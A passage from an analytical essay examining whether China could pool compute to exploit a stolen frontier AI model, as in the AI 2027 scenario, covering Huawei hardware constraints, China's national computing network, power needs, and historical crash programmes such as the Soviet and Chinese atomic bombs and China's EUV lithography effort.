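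A project can avoid most of these problems by giving each make of chip its own task, or its own group in a DiLoCo run. The Google team tried the second option with two generations of its own chips and a 2-billion-weight model. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added a further 10% variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Removing that requirement raised this to 100%, and the model scored about as well. Mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips would be harder, because they don't share one maker's software as Google's chips do.

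### Running the stolen model on Huawei chips

The thief first has to fit the model into memory. Dean's example model has 10 trillion weights in 5 terabytes, or 4 bits per weight. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 40 chips. Each running copy of the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

The 40 chips are enough only if the weights stay in their 4-bit format. Chips have circuits for particular number formats, and a model made for Nvidia's newest chips may use one that Huawei's chips can't calculate with. The thief could convert the weights to 16 bits without losing anything, but the model would then fill about 160 chips and run more slowly, since it would have to move four times as much data for each word it produces. Converting to another small format saves memory but rounds the numbers, so engineers would have to check that the model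 hasn't got worse. They could also store the weights in 4 bits and expand them just before use, which takes some extra calculation.

Further training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store the proposed change to each weight and a running record of past changes. With common methods, this comes to about 16 bytes per weight, or 160 terabytes for Dean's model. Training one copy would require at least 1,250 of Huawei's 910C chips.

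Software is another obstacle, because Nvidia's chips run programs written for CUDA, its programming platform, and Huawei's chips use a different platform. The most important programs are kernels, short routines for operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers tune them to a chip's memory and circuits, so a kernel written for an Nvidia chip is little help on a Huawei chip. Even after stealing the victim's code, the thief would have to rewrite the kernels for Huawei's chips.

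Chinese companies have already done much of this work for their own models. If the stolen model has a similar architecture, most of the kernels it needs already exist for Huawei's chips, and only the unusual parts need new ones. But practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that adapting and tuning models for domestic chips still takes engineering time, which adds to the problem of the chip shortage.

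The thief could start using the model before any of this was done. About half of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025 was in chips from Nvidia and AMD, mostly Nvidia. The stolen model could run on those chips within days or weeks, and copies of it could help rewrite the software for the Huawei half.

### Huawei's large systems

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. CloudMatrix 384, which it announced a week after AI 2027 came out, joins 384 of its 910C chips with links fast enough for them to share memory and split the work within a model's layers. Nvidia's comparable system, the NVL72, joins 72 chips. ChinaTalk rates each 910C at 0.77 of an H100, which gives CloudMatrix 384 the processing performance of about 300 H100s. Its 49 terabytes of memory could hold two copies of Dean's model, even at 16 bits per weight. It uses more power than Nvidia's system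 for the same work.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026, is designed to join up to 8,192 of the newer Ascend 950 chips. Practitioners at the conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". If the Ascend 950 is also less powerful than an H100, DeepCent would need at least 150 full SuperPoDs to get the 1.2 million H100e for its large training runs, and would have to connect them over slower links.

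Graylin considers this approach expensive but viable for training, and much less effective at lowering the cost of running models. That is a serious weakness for a thief, who wants to run as many automated researchers as possible.

Other Chinese companies build large systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a domestic cluster with 100,000 chips from the server maker Sugon. According to Zhao's *China trains trillion-parameter AI model on domestic chips, challenging Nvidia's training monopoly*, the delivery company Meituan reportedly trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Huawei chips. If so, a large training run can already be done on a single Chinese make of chip. The run may not have been efficient, though, and Chinese laboratories still train most of their best models on Nvidia chips abroad.

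### Could the stolen model fix utilisation in a month?

In AI 2027, DeepCent starts with a mix of weaker chips, many of which lack CUDA, and its training code is slow and often fails. Kokotajlo and colleagues think fixing these problems is mostly a matter of effort and testing, so in their scenario Agent-2 raises utilisation to only slightly below the American level "within a month or so".

This is plausible for the software. An AI can check a new kernel by timing it and comparing its output with the original's, and thousands of copies can work on different kernels at once. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering. The American level also isn't very high. Meta got only about 40% of its chips' rated performance when it trained Llama 3, its largest model of 2024.

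Other causes of low utilisation would take longer to fix. Software can't give a chip faster memory or a data centre better cables. Some faults appear only when tens of thousands of chips have been running together for days, so extra copies of Agent-2 can't find them much sooner, and each test takes chips away from research. Human engineers also have to replace broken parts and rewire racks.

A month therefore seems reasonable for running the model on one make of chip, but optimistic for large training runs on Huawei hardware, let alone on mixed hardware. The MemX example suggests how much the project might lose in the meantime. Chip Y, which has less mature software, achieves about 62% of chip X's utilisation. If the Nvidia half of China's pool ran as well as an American company's chips and the other half reached 62% of that, the pool's relative utilisation would be 81%, close to the 80%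 assumed earlier. This is one small test with two unnamed makes, so the match is partly luck. The average would also fall as Huawei's share grew.

### Power and construction

AI 2027's Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) draws 2 gigawatts for 2 million H100e in February 2027, and 4 gigawatts for 5 million in August. With Chinese hardware it would probably need much more. OpenAI used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025, and Europe 2031's figures imply that China's chips need roughly 2.3 times the world average. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5 kilowatts per H100e, or 5 gigawatts for 2 million. Smuggled Nvidia chips would lower the total, but 2 gigawatts looks possible only if they make up most of the site.

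A campus of this size also needs substations, cooling and many large buildings. At Epoch AI's American prices, building one would cost about $9 billion per gigawatt excluding chips, or $18 billion to $36 billion for 2 to 4 gigawatts. Finding that much power in one place is harder. The largest spare capacity Epoch AI found at any American gas plant was about 800 megawatts, and American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests above 200 megawatts.

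China's advantages here include long-distance lines that each carry over 10 gigawatts and a government that can overrule local objections. AI 2027 puts the CDZ beside the world's largest nuclear plant. The plant already exists, but the state would have to find other power for its current customers.

Construction would still take time. The developer Crusoe began building OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in mid-2024 and planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in about two years. In 2025, Epoch AI listed the campus at 240 megawatts. xAI got the first part of Colossus running in about four months in 2024, but it used an existing empty factory and brought in its own generators. The CDZ reaches 2 gigawatts about eight months after its founding in mid-2026, adding capacity each month at five times the rate planned for Abilene. That seems too fast unless construction began well before the official founding.

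Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, so even a 4-gigawatt campus might eventually have to split training runs with other sites.

The state could fill the campus with chips already running elsewhere. Moving them adds nothing to the national stock, and the chips sit idle while engineers remove, transport, reinstall and retest them. Racks built for one site's cooling and cabling may not fit another's. The campus also needs the same power and buildings as it would for new chips.

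Sending new chips to the campus avoids these problems and is probably fast enough. If the project commands 75% of the country's chips and uses a fifth of them for large training runs, the campus needs 15% of the national stock. At the 1.7-fold yearly growth estimated for 2026, a campus that receives 80% of new chips would hold 15% of the stock in about five months and a third in a year. The state could leave the older chips where they are and use them for rollouts, artificial data and small experiments. Moving them makes sense mainly if the state is unwilling to run the stolen model at so many sites, or if imports stop and few new chips arrive.

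## What has China pooled so far, and for whom?

China has been openly linking its data centres since February 2022, for reasons that have little to do with stolen models. The programme is called East Data, West Compute. Demand for computing comes mostly from eastern cities, while the west has cheap electricity, cool weather and empty land. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, planned eight regional hubs with ten clusters of data centres and set out to move computing work to them.

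Data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour for electricity, less than half the price around Beijing or in the Yangtze delta, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. By May 2026 the region had 297,000 petaflops of AI computing power, about a seventh of the national total.

Inner Mongolia's capacity is about 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) if officials count 16-bit operations. They probably do, since Securities Times (2026) reports that a Guangdong provincial target specifies 16-bit. But American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* assumes lower precision, and so converts the 190,000 petaflops expected in Guizhou province to only 47,000 H100s.

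On the 16-bit reading, China had 2.2 million H100e in June 2026. It had 2.6 million at the end of September, based on the figures in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The June figure is a little below the 2.4 to 2.7 million estimated earlier for mid-2026, perhaps because officials miss some smuggled chips. The government's target for the end of 2030 is 9.8 million, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). OpenAI alone might have about 7 million by the end of 2026.

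### From hubs to a network

In December 2023, five central agencies published a plan to speed up work on a national computing network (Xinhua, *China accelerates building of national computing power network*, 2023). The five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes the network and further work on East Data, West Compute (Wang and Wu, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, 2026). In April 2026, the Politburo listed the computing network as one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics.

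American export controls explain much of this interest. Schaefer argues in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the controls are pushing China to get more work out of the chips it already has. The network is supposed to send jobs to underused data centres, and the same five-year plan also aims to stop local officials from wasting money on new ones.

The physical links have advanced furthest. The NDRC said at a press conference in June 2026 that, by the end of 2025, operators had laid 145 trunk fibre cables around the hubs and a signal from any province could reach any hub in under 20 milliseconds. A plan the State Council approved in November adds connections of 400 and 800 gigabits a second. One 800-gigabit channel could carry the 5-terabyte model in Dean's example in under a minute.

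### How a user gets computing power

Under the industry ministry's 2025 interconnection plan, providers' public computing capacity receives standard identifiers, which national, regional and industry platforms collect. Users who want to rent chips can then search for capacity, check what it offers and send work to it. The ministry wanted the standards and platforms in place by 2026, and nearly all public capacity connected by 2028.

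"Public" seems to mean capacity that a provider offers to others, whoever owns it. ByteDance's cloud service would then belong on the platforms, but the chips ByteDance keeps for its own research would not. This exclusion matters for a command project because much of China's best training hardware is probably in such private clusters.

The main marketplace has more than 10,000 business users, over 200 providers and some 2,000 products, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Competition between providers largely sets prices. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang rents out computing power, told China Securities Journal (2026) that customers should decide how to combine chips from different sellers, because they care most about the cost. He sees the state's job as providing the links this market runs on.

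Local governments then refund part of the rent through computing vouchers. The NDRC encouraged the vouchers nationally in December 2023, and American Affairs lists what several cities offer.

| City | Share of computing costs refunded |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% on Chinese chips, 30% on foreign ones |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | up to 60% |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |

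A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, and Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These sums help a start-up adapt an existing model but are far below the cost of frontier research. Hangzhou's whole programme totals 10 billion yuan over four years, or roughly $370 million a year across all recipients. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for its share of two data centres.

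The operators are both state and private companies. China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, run large data centres and much of the fibre. Sugon, a state-backed server maker, runs a central site in Zhengzhou. Private cloud companies also sell capacity.

No central office yet decides where each computing job runs across the country. Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first is a live database of the nation's computing resources, which included about 70% of capacity by July. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between cooperating firms. The third, in which jobs move freely between providers without users noticing, could take one or two decades.

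The other official figures on monitoring differ slightly from Gao's. In August, HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* put the share under unified monitoring at just over 60% and said the scheduling platform was being trialled. In September the industry ministry announced that its own platform had achieved nationwide monitoring, with all 31 mainland provinces connected. The agencies may be counting different things, since a province can connect its platform without every data centre there reporting to it. The November plan still lists a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling as something to build.

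### The $295 billion draft

In June 2026, a leak revealed a much larger spending plan. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a five-year programme of connected data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, which would squeeze out Nvidia and AMD. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some bank loans and private capital.

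The planners wanted to connect the country's scattered data centres by 2028. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how the state network would work with the private data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The $295 billion doesn't include those companies' own spending. The sources also said the plan was in early discussions and its details could change.

The budget averages $59 billion a year, about 8% of the $725 billion that large American technology companies planned to spend in 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because construction is cheaper in China and the Chinese figure covers only the state's programme. Still, at 80% domestic content, the supply of Chinese chips would limit the programme more than money would.

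Beijing does not seem to have announced a final version with that budget and that 80% quota. It has made several related decisions since:

- In August an official at the NDRC's information centre forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the network by 2030, mostly from outside the state. This is double the draft's budget, which Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, gives as about 2 trillion yuan.
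- In September the industry ministry published a plan with 3.8 trillion yuan for information infrastructure of all kinds by 2030. That is less than the August figure for the computing network alone, so the two agencies clearly count differently.
- In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the network in joint guidelines.
- In November three agencies added support for clusters of more than 10,000 chips.

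On domestic chips, the Guangdong plan published that same day only encourages data centres to prefer them.

The clearest statement of who will lead the work came on 18 June, nine days after news of the draft spread. An NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the agency would coordinate and guide (Zhang (2026), in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). She said at the same press conference that both the technology and the arrangements for monitoring and scheduling computing power still needed a breakthrough. The first remark is weak evidence on its own, because Chinese officials often describe state-led programmes in market language. The second is stronger evidence, because an agency has little reason to invent a weakness in its own programme.

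### Idle centres and rival provinces

Officials admit that the earlier building boom went badly in places. Xinhua's report on a September 2026 industry conference lists scattered sites, an unclear inventory, slow monitoring and poor coordination between regions. In a July report, Xinhua blames regions that each built for themselves and left "computing islands" with different standards.

Figures for idle capacity are scarce. A Sugon manager told Xinhua that coordinated scheduling had raised use across the company's network from under 50% to full capacity. He was promoting its service, and full use is hard to believe, but the starting figure is plausible. Neither that figure nor ChinaTalk's assumption of 20% comes from a survey of data centres.

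RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) calls the allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and counts it among the wasteful parts of China's industrial policy, but doesn't estimate the loss. Tencent's experience suggests how the problem affects a large buyer. While local centres had chips to spare, Tencent, one of China's strongest AI companies, couldn't buy the chips it wanted for long periods. As a result, it spent 79.2 billion yuan on equipment and buildings in 2025, only 3% more than the year before and less than it had planned.

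These facts are compatible if the spare chips are of little use for training large models, as a few hundred older accelerators at one site would be. A project with stolen weights could still use such a site to generate training data, if it trusted the site with a copy of the model.

The spread across small sites is also hard to measure. 24 Chasa reports that 52 Chinese centres have more than 10,000 AI chips each, or at least 520,000 in total. If these chips were all as powerful as Huawei's 910C, they would equal 400,000 H100s, about 15% of the official total for September. That is a minimum, since some of the centres are much larger. A project that could use just these 52 sites would avoid most of the difficulty of using scattered chips.

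Rivalry between provinces explains some of the duplication. Local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in favoured industries during their terms, so they copy each other's policies and compete for the same firms. Guangdong aims for 1 million H100e by 2028, almost half of what the whole country had in mid-2026. Under its June 2026 plan, Chongqing would be able to schedule 100,000 H100e by 2027, partly through a deal to use data centres in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 km away.

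In July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that he warned against disorderly expansion and destructive competition when he visited a hub in Inner Mongolia in October 2026. The repeated warning suggests that local governments hadn't changed much in between.

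The competition has benefits too. American Affairs points out that some inland provinces have found useful roles. Guizhou has no leading AI company but has more than fifty data centres, and its power company built substations and 130 dedicated lines to supply one cluster. This experience would help a government set up a large site quickly.

### What a command project could use

Of the four degrees of pooling, China's policy is closest to rented capacity. Vouchers spread small amounts of computing power among many firms, and the industry ministry is testing "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for small businesses. According to one forecast presented at a conference in Hunan, 85% of China's AI computing power will be used to run finished models by 2030. All of this runs counter to a single project, which would have to move computing power from many users to one.

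The state steers companies to buy chips from certain domestic makers and to build data centers at hubs in certain regions. These parts of the policy resemble the state allocating chips, but neither sends the chips to one user.

Some Chinese experts hope for more than a market. In October 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, which Ginger River Review translated. Liu calls computing power a matter of national security and wants to join the country's scattered resources into "one immense supercomputer". He cites a test in which training across sites 2,000 km apart was 98% as efficient as training at one site. Another adviser, Dong Yu of Tsinghua University, expects national strategy to shift from separate technical projects to developing chips, systems, models and applications together, according to Yesky's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署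 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*.

Liu proposes the supercomputer as a way around the chip shortage and wants it to serve industry as well as defence. He doesn't suggest giving it to one laboratory. A command project could still use the same equipment, and three parts of it would save time.

The government could use the register to find out where many of the chips are and how busy their owners keep them. In 2022 it would have had to start by asking for this information. At 60% to 70% coverage, the register would include roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million H100e in mid-2026. The earlier example estimating the gain from pooling assumed that the state commanded 75% of the country's chips, more than this register covered. Officials could find the rest by other means, but the chips most likely to be missing from the register are those that companies smuggled in or keep for their own research.

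The fibre links would let the project send out new weights and collect results without building a network first. The state telecom companies have data centres and engineers, and the government appoints their managers, so it could reassign their chips with less argument than at Alibaba or ByteDance. The $295 billion draft would increase these companies' share of the national chip stock, perhaps greatly by 2030, though their chips would mostly come from Huawei and other domestic makers.

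Scheduling is still missing, but it is less of an obstacle than Gao Wen's timetable suggests. His estimate of one or two decades is for a system that automatically moves thousands of unrelated users' jobs between providers. A single project could assign each data centre one task by hand and leave it unchanged for months. The project would need authority over the data centres and a secure way to run the model at each one, neither of which a marketplace provides.

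The existing network would probably save a command project some months of preparation, but it wouldn't give the project many more chips. It also does little to solve the political problem of taking chips from their users.

### Did nationalisation begin in mid-2026?

AI 2027 forecasts that the General Secretary will commit fully to AI in mid-2026 and begin to nationalise AI research. It correctly predicted that the leadership would pay more attention to computing power around then. The Politburo made its decision in April, and news of the $295 billion draft followed in June. But what the government has done so far looks very different from the forecast.

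| | AI 2027, second half of 2026 | Public record to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent | Companies remain separate and compete for chips |
| Existing chips | The collective uses almost 50% | Owners keep them, and the state monitors a growing share |
| New chips | Over 80% go to one site | Hubs, provinces and private firms all build |
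| Main use | Catching up with OpenBrain | Cheaper computing for many users |

Sugon's 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou is the first all-domestic machine of that size and would be an obvious place to begin a national project. But HK01 reports that the cluster is running more than 300 kinds of computing task in 26 fields, including new materials and drugs.

In October 2026 the government founded China National Data Group, a large state company. Its job is to develop data resources and connect data infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an*. Cleaner and more plentiful data would help anyone training a model in China, but the announcement doesn't mention taking over AI laboratories or their chips. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach to AI and is supporting several.

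State media would not report a secret project, so the public record can't rule one out. But to stay hidden, it would have to be much smaller than the one in AI 2027. By the official count, China added about 700,000 H100e between the end of March and the end of September 2026. A site that received 80% of them would have about 570,000 and would draw 1.4 gigawatts, at the 2.5 kilowatts per H100e estimated earlier for Chinese hardware. Satellites could see the buildings and substations, and Chinese companies would notice that most of the country's new chips had stopped reaching them. A team with 20,000 or 30,000 chips at a military or telecom site would be much easier to hide, and could study a stolen model without pooling anything.

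## What do earlier state crash programmes show?

Governments have tried before to catch up with a rival by concentrating people and materials on projects that used foreign knowledge. The Soviet atomic bomb is the closest precedent for AI 2027's project, because spies stole the design and the state then organised a large part of its industry around it. China has also run such programmes, first for its own bomb, missiles and satellite, and now for advanced chips.

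### Four years of theft without pooling

In October 1941, Soviet spies obtained the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. The Soviet government did nothing with it, the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence and the secret police, suspected that his British agents were feeding him false information. The Americans were also slow to act on the report. The head of their programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

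Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later told the Soviets how plutonium behaves and how the Americans planned to build a plutonium bomb. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's research, recounts that Soviet leaders knew a great deal about the American project by mid-1945 but felt no urgency. In May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

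Stalin responded to the bombing of Hiroshima within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 he created a nine-member Special Committee, led by Beria and including two scientists, and a directorate to manage the new plants. In October, Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The following January, Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

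The Soviet state held valuable stolen material for almost four years before it pooled substantial resources. In AI 2027, China starts pooling its chips before it steals the model, because it is falling behind. The Soviet case suggests that a government may need a more visible shock than its spies' reports to start pooling resources.

### Where the people and the time went

Holloway gave the Atomic Heritage Foundation official figures for the Soviet project's workforce in 1951.

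| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | 200,000 |
| Prospecting for and mining uranium in the Soviet Union | over 100,000 |
| Construction | over 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants and plutonium production | about 100,000 |

About half of these people were searching for or mining uranium. Roughly 400,000 worked inside the Soviet Union, or one in every 450 inhabitants, in a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. At its peak, the American project employed one in every thousand inhabitants of the United States. The Soviet figures are from two years after the first test, when the mines were supplying a growing arsenal, so the workforce was probably smaller in 1949.

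In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get uranium. The Americans claimed to control about 90% of the world's supply. They had also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviets were due to occupy. A Soviet team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946.

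The Soviet Union started its experimental reactor in December 1946 and tested its first bomb 32 months later, in August 1949. It had originally aimed for 1947. The Americans had taken 31 months from their first reactor to their first test. Even with a stolen design, the Soviets were no faster between these two steps, partly because faults closed their first plutonium production reactor for a year.

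Uranium may have held the Soviets back so much because the theft had already solved another problem. Ord considers the plutonium for the American plutonium bomb comparatively simple and cheap to obtain. The biggest difficulty was implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium inwards. Fuchs gave the Soviets a working solution to that, so their remaining work was mostly mining, building and running plants.

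Western scientists who passed on secrets may have saved the Soviet Union about two years, according to estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists. Holloway gives no figure, but he thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, only more slowly. The two-year estimate fits the fact that the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The simpler gun-type bomb needs that uranium but not implosion, so without the stolen design they might have had to wait at least until then. On the two-year estimate, the theft shortened a crash programme of about six years by a third.

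Secrecy reduced the value of the stolen material. Kurchatov couldn't tell most colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and let them repeat the work. Many concluded that he had remarkable intuition. A stolen AI model would be harder to disguise, because researchers would have to use it directly. The state could limit access to people it trusted, but then fewer of its researchers would benefit.

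### Do chips now play uranium's part?

A stolen model is of little use without chips, just as the bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union was of little use without plutonium. America has tried to keep both chips and nuclear material from its rivals. Even a small stock obtained early, such as smuggled Nvidia chips or the uranium the Soviets took from Germany, can save a lot of time.

But a chip shortage may be harder to end than the Soviet uranium shortage was. Uranium is plentiful in low-grade ore, so, as Ord points out, nobody could control the supply for long. Once Stalin made it a priority, geologists and miners could find more. China has been under tight American chip controls since October 2022 and still can't make enough memory for its AI chips. Sending 200,000 extra workers into factories wouldn't help much without the right machines.

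A state that already has chips can put a stolen model to work at once, whereas Kurchatov's Soviet bomb programme had to create a whole industry before it could build from its design. The state's disadvantage is that the number of chips it needs to keep up in research rises with the number the victim has, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fixed.

### China's bomb, missiles and satellite

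In January 1955 China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb. Their ally, the Soviet Union, openly provided much of the early help. In October 1957 it promised a sample bomb, technical data and missiles. Soviet engineers helped design and equip several plants, including one at Lanzhou for enriching uranium. In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to send the sample bomb, and in August 1960 it called its experts home. They left behind unfinished plants and took many of the drawings with them.

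China had nearly the opposite problem to Stalin's, because it had much of the equipment for making bomb material but no bomb design, so its physicists had to work one out. Its plutonium reactor was delayed, and the first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou instead. The Chinese named the bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal.

China's nuclear programme competed with the rest of the country for money and materials during a famine. In 1961 some leaders wanted to suspend it, but Mao sided with those who wanted to continue. By then the nuclear ministry needed special metals, chemicals and instruments from other ministries, which had their own plans to fulfil.

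In November 1962 the Communist Party leadership therefore created a Central Special Committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai. Its other members were seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank, some responsible for metals, chemicals and machine building. Zhou could settle disputes between ministries at its meetings and tell each ministry what to deliver. According to the official Chinese account, 26 ministries, 20 provinces and about 900 factories, institutes and universities took part.

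China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, less than two years after the committee began work. It fired a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched a satellite in 1970.

The committee's main contribution to the first test was probably to stop other ministries from holding up the last stage. The Lanzhou plant was well advanced by late 1962, and the nuclear ministry had already proposed a two-year schedule. The bomb took almost ten years from the decision in 1955.

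After losing Soviet help, China was in some respects like a state that steals a model once and then loses access, because it had to finish the job without updates or advice. China managed this because, like the Soviet Union, it had trained physicists and engineers. It also had time, since a bomb design that worked in 1960 would still work in 1964.

### Money without a commander

China's push to make its own chips was much less centralised at first. In September 2014, the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The finance ministry held more than a quarter of the fund, but according to TechNode (2022), the fund followed a market-oriented model in which its managers bought stakes in companies.

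The fund's early results were poor. Local companies supplied 15.1% of China's chip market when it began and 15.7% five years later, according to figures in the South China Morning Post. The China Project's *Mayhem in China's semiconductor industry as 'chips madmen' are arrested* reports that the fund put over 54.5 billion yuan into one company, Tsinghua Unigroup, between 2018 and 2021. Unigroup expanded too fast, ran up more than 200 billion yuan of debt and went through a bankruptcy restructuring. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* names a co-president of Unigroup and several of the fund's executives, including its former president, as targets of anti-corruption investigations.

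Two other chipmakers, Wuhan Hongxin and Quanxin, stopped work and dismissed their staff in 2021 after using up their government money, according to *Exposing China's Semiconductor Vulnerabilities*, an article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet.

Market share over five years is a harsh test, because new chip plants take years to build and bring to full production. Taipei Times (2022) counts investments in 23 chip companies between 2014 and 2019 and describes the results as substantial. The fund backed SMIC, which now makes China's most advanced processors, and Yangtze Memory, a strong memory-chip producer. Yangtze Memory was a subsidiary of Unigroup, the group behind the fund's best-known failure.

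Beijing responded to the mixed record by spending more. In May 2024 it began a third round of 344 billion yuan. Fortune (2024) describes this as almost as much as the first two rounds combined, while China Policy's *nudging private investment toward chip self-sufficiency amid corruption and market concerns* puts it at slightly more. Either way, the three rounds total close to 700 billion yuan. China Policy also mentions that central and local officials had different incentives, a problem that resembles the rivalry between provinces over data centres.

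A priority in Beijing does not automatically become a single project. For years the state treated chips as a strategic goal, but its funds still spread money across many companies, some of them badly run.

### The secret lithography project

A second part of the chip drive looks much more like a command project. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. These machines print the finest circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. American pressure has kept ASML from selling any to China.

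Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering their old employer's machines. China had begun recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan. Intermediaries bought parts from older machines, some at auction. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk.

The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi Jinping who heads the Communist Party's science and technology commission, is responsible for the wider chip strategy. Recruits received identity cards with false names. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, and many employees sleep at work during the week.

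The project stayed out of the news for years, despite its size. It was easier to hide than a large pool of AI chips would be, because it took up only a factory floor and some engineers, and few outsiders would notice they were missing.

Reuters' sources say copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. A stolen model is easier to exploit in this respect, because the file contains much of what training produced and works without the people who made it. The lithography team still lacks optics as good as those of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make.

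By early 2025 the prototype was producing extreme-ultraviolet light, but it had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Kurchatov's first target was also two years too early.

Since then, progress has been clearer on the older generation of machines. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had started producing immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The company planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and its machines still needed testing. ASML makes about 130 immersion DUV machines a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). China imported about 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024, so 20 domestic machines would replace less than half of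 those imports.

Potkin still described the EUV prototype as years from production. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed to foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

The same month, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it rates at just over 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The real gap may be larger, because the company seems to measure the light at the source, while ASML measures what is left after collecting it (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten years and suspected that such announcements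 were partly meant to weaken export controls or attract funding.

ASML needed 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses this history to suggest the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasts of Chinese EUV machines in large-scale commercial use, and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. China might be faster because it can study a working machine. But ASML had more than 5,000 suppliers, and a government can't acquire all of their know-how by offering signing bonuses. The late 2030s would be several years after 2031, the date in Dean's story about China winning the race.

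### Where the comparison breaks down

The table sets the command projects beside the one in AI 2027.

| | Soviet bomb | Chinese bomb | Chinese EUV machine | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from abroad | Stolen design, German uranium | Soviet plants and training | Ex-ASML engineers, used parts | Weights, research secrets, smuggled chips |
| Main shortage | Uranium | Bomb design, special materials | Precision optics | AI chips |
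| Who directs it | Beria's committee | Zhou's committee | The state, with Huawei coordinating | The state, with DeepCent leading |
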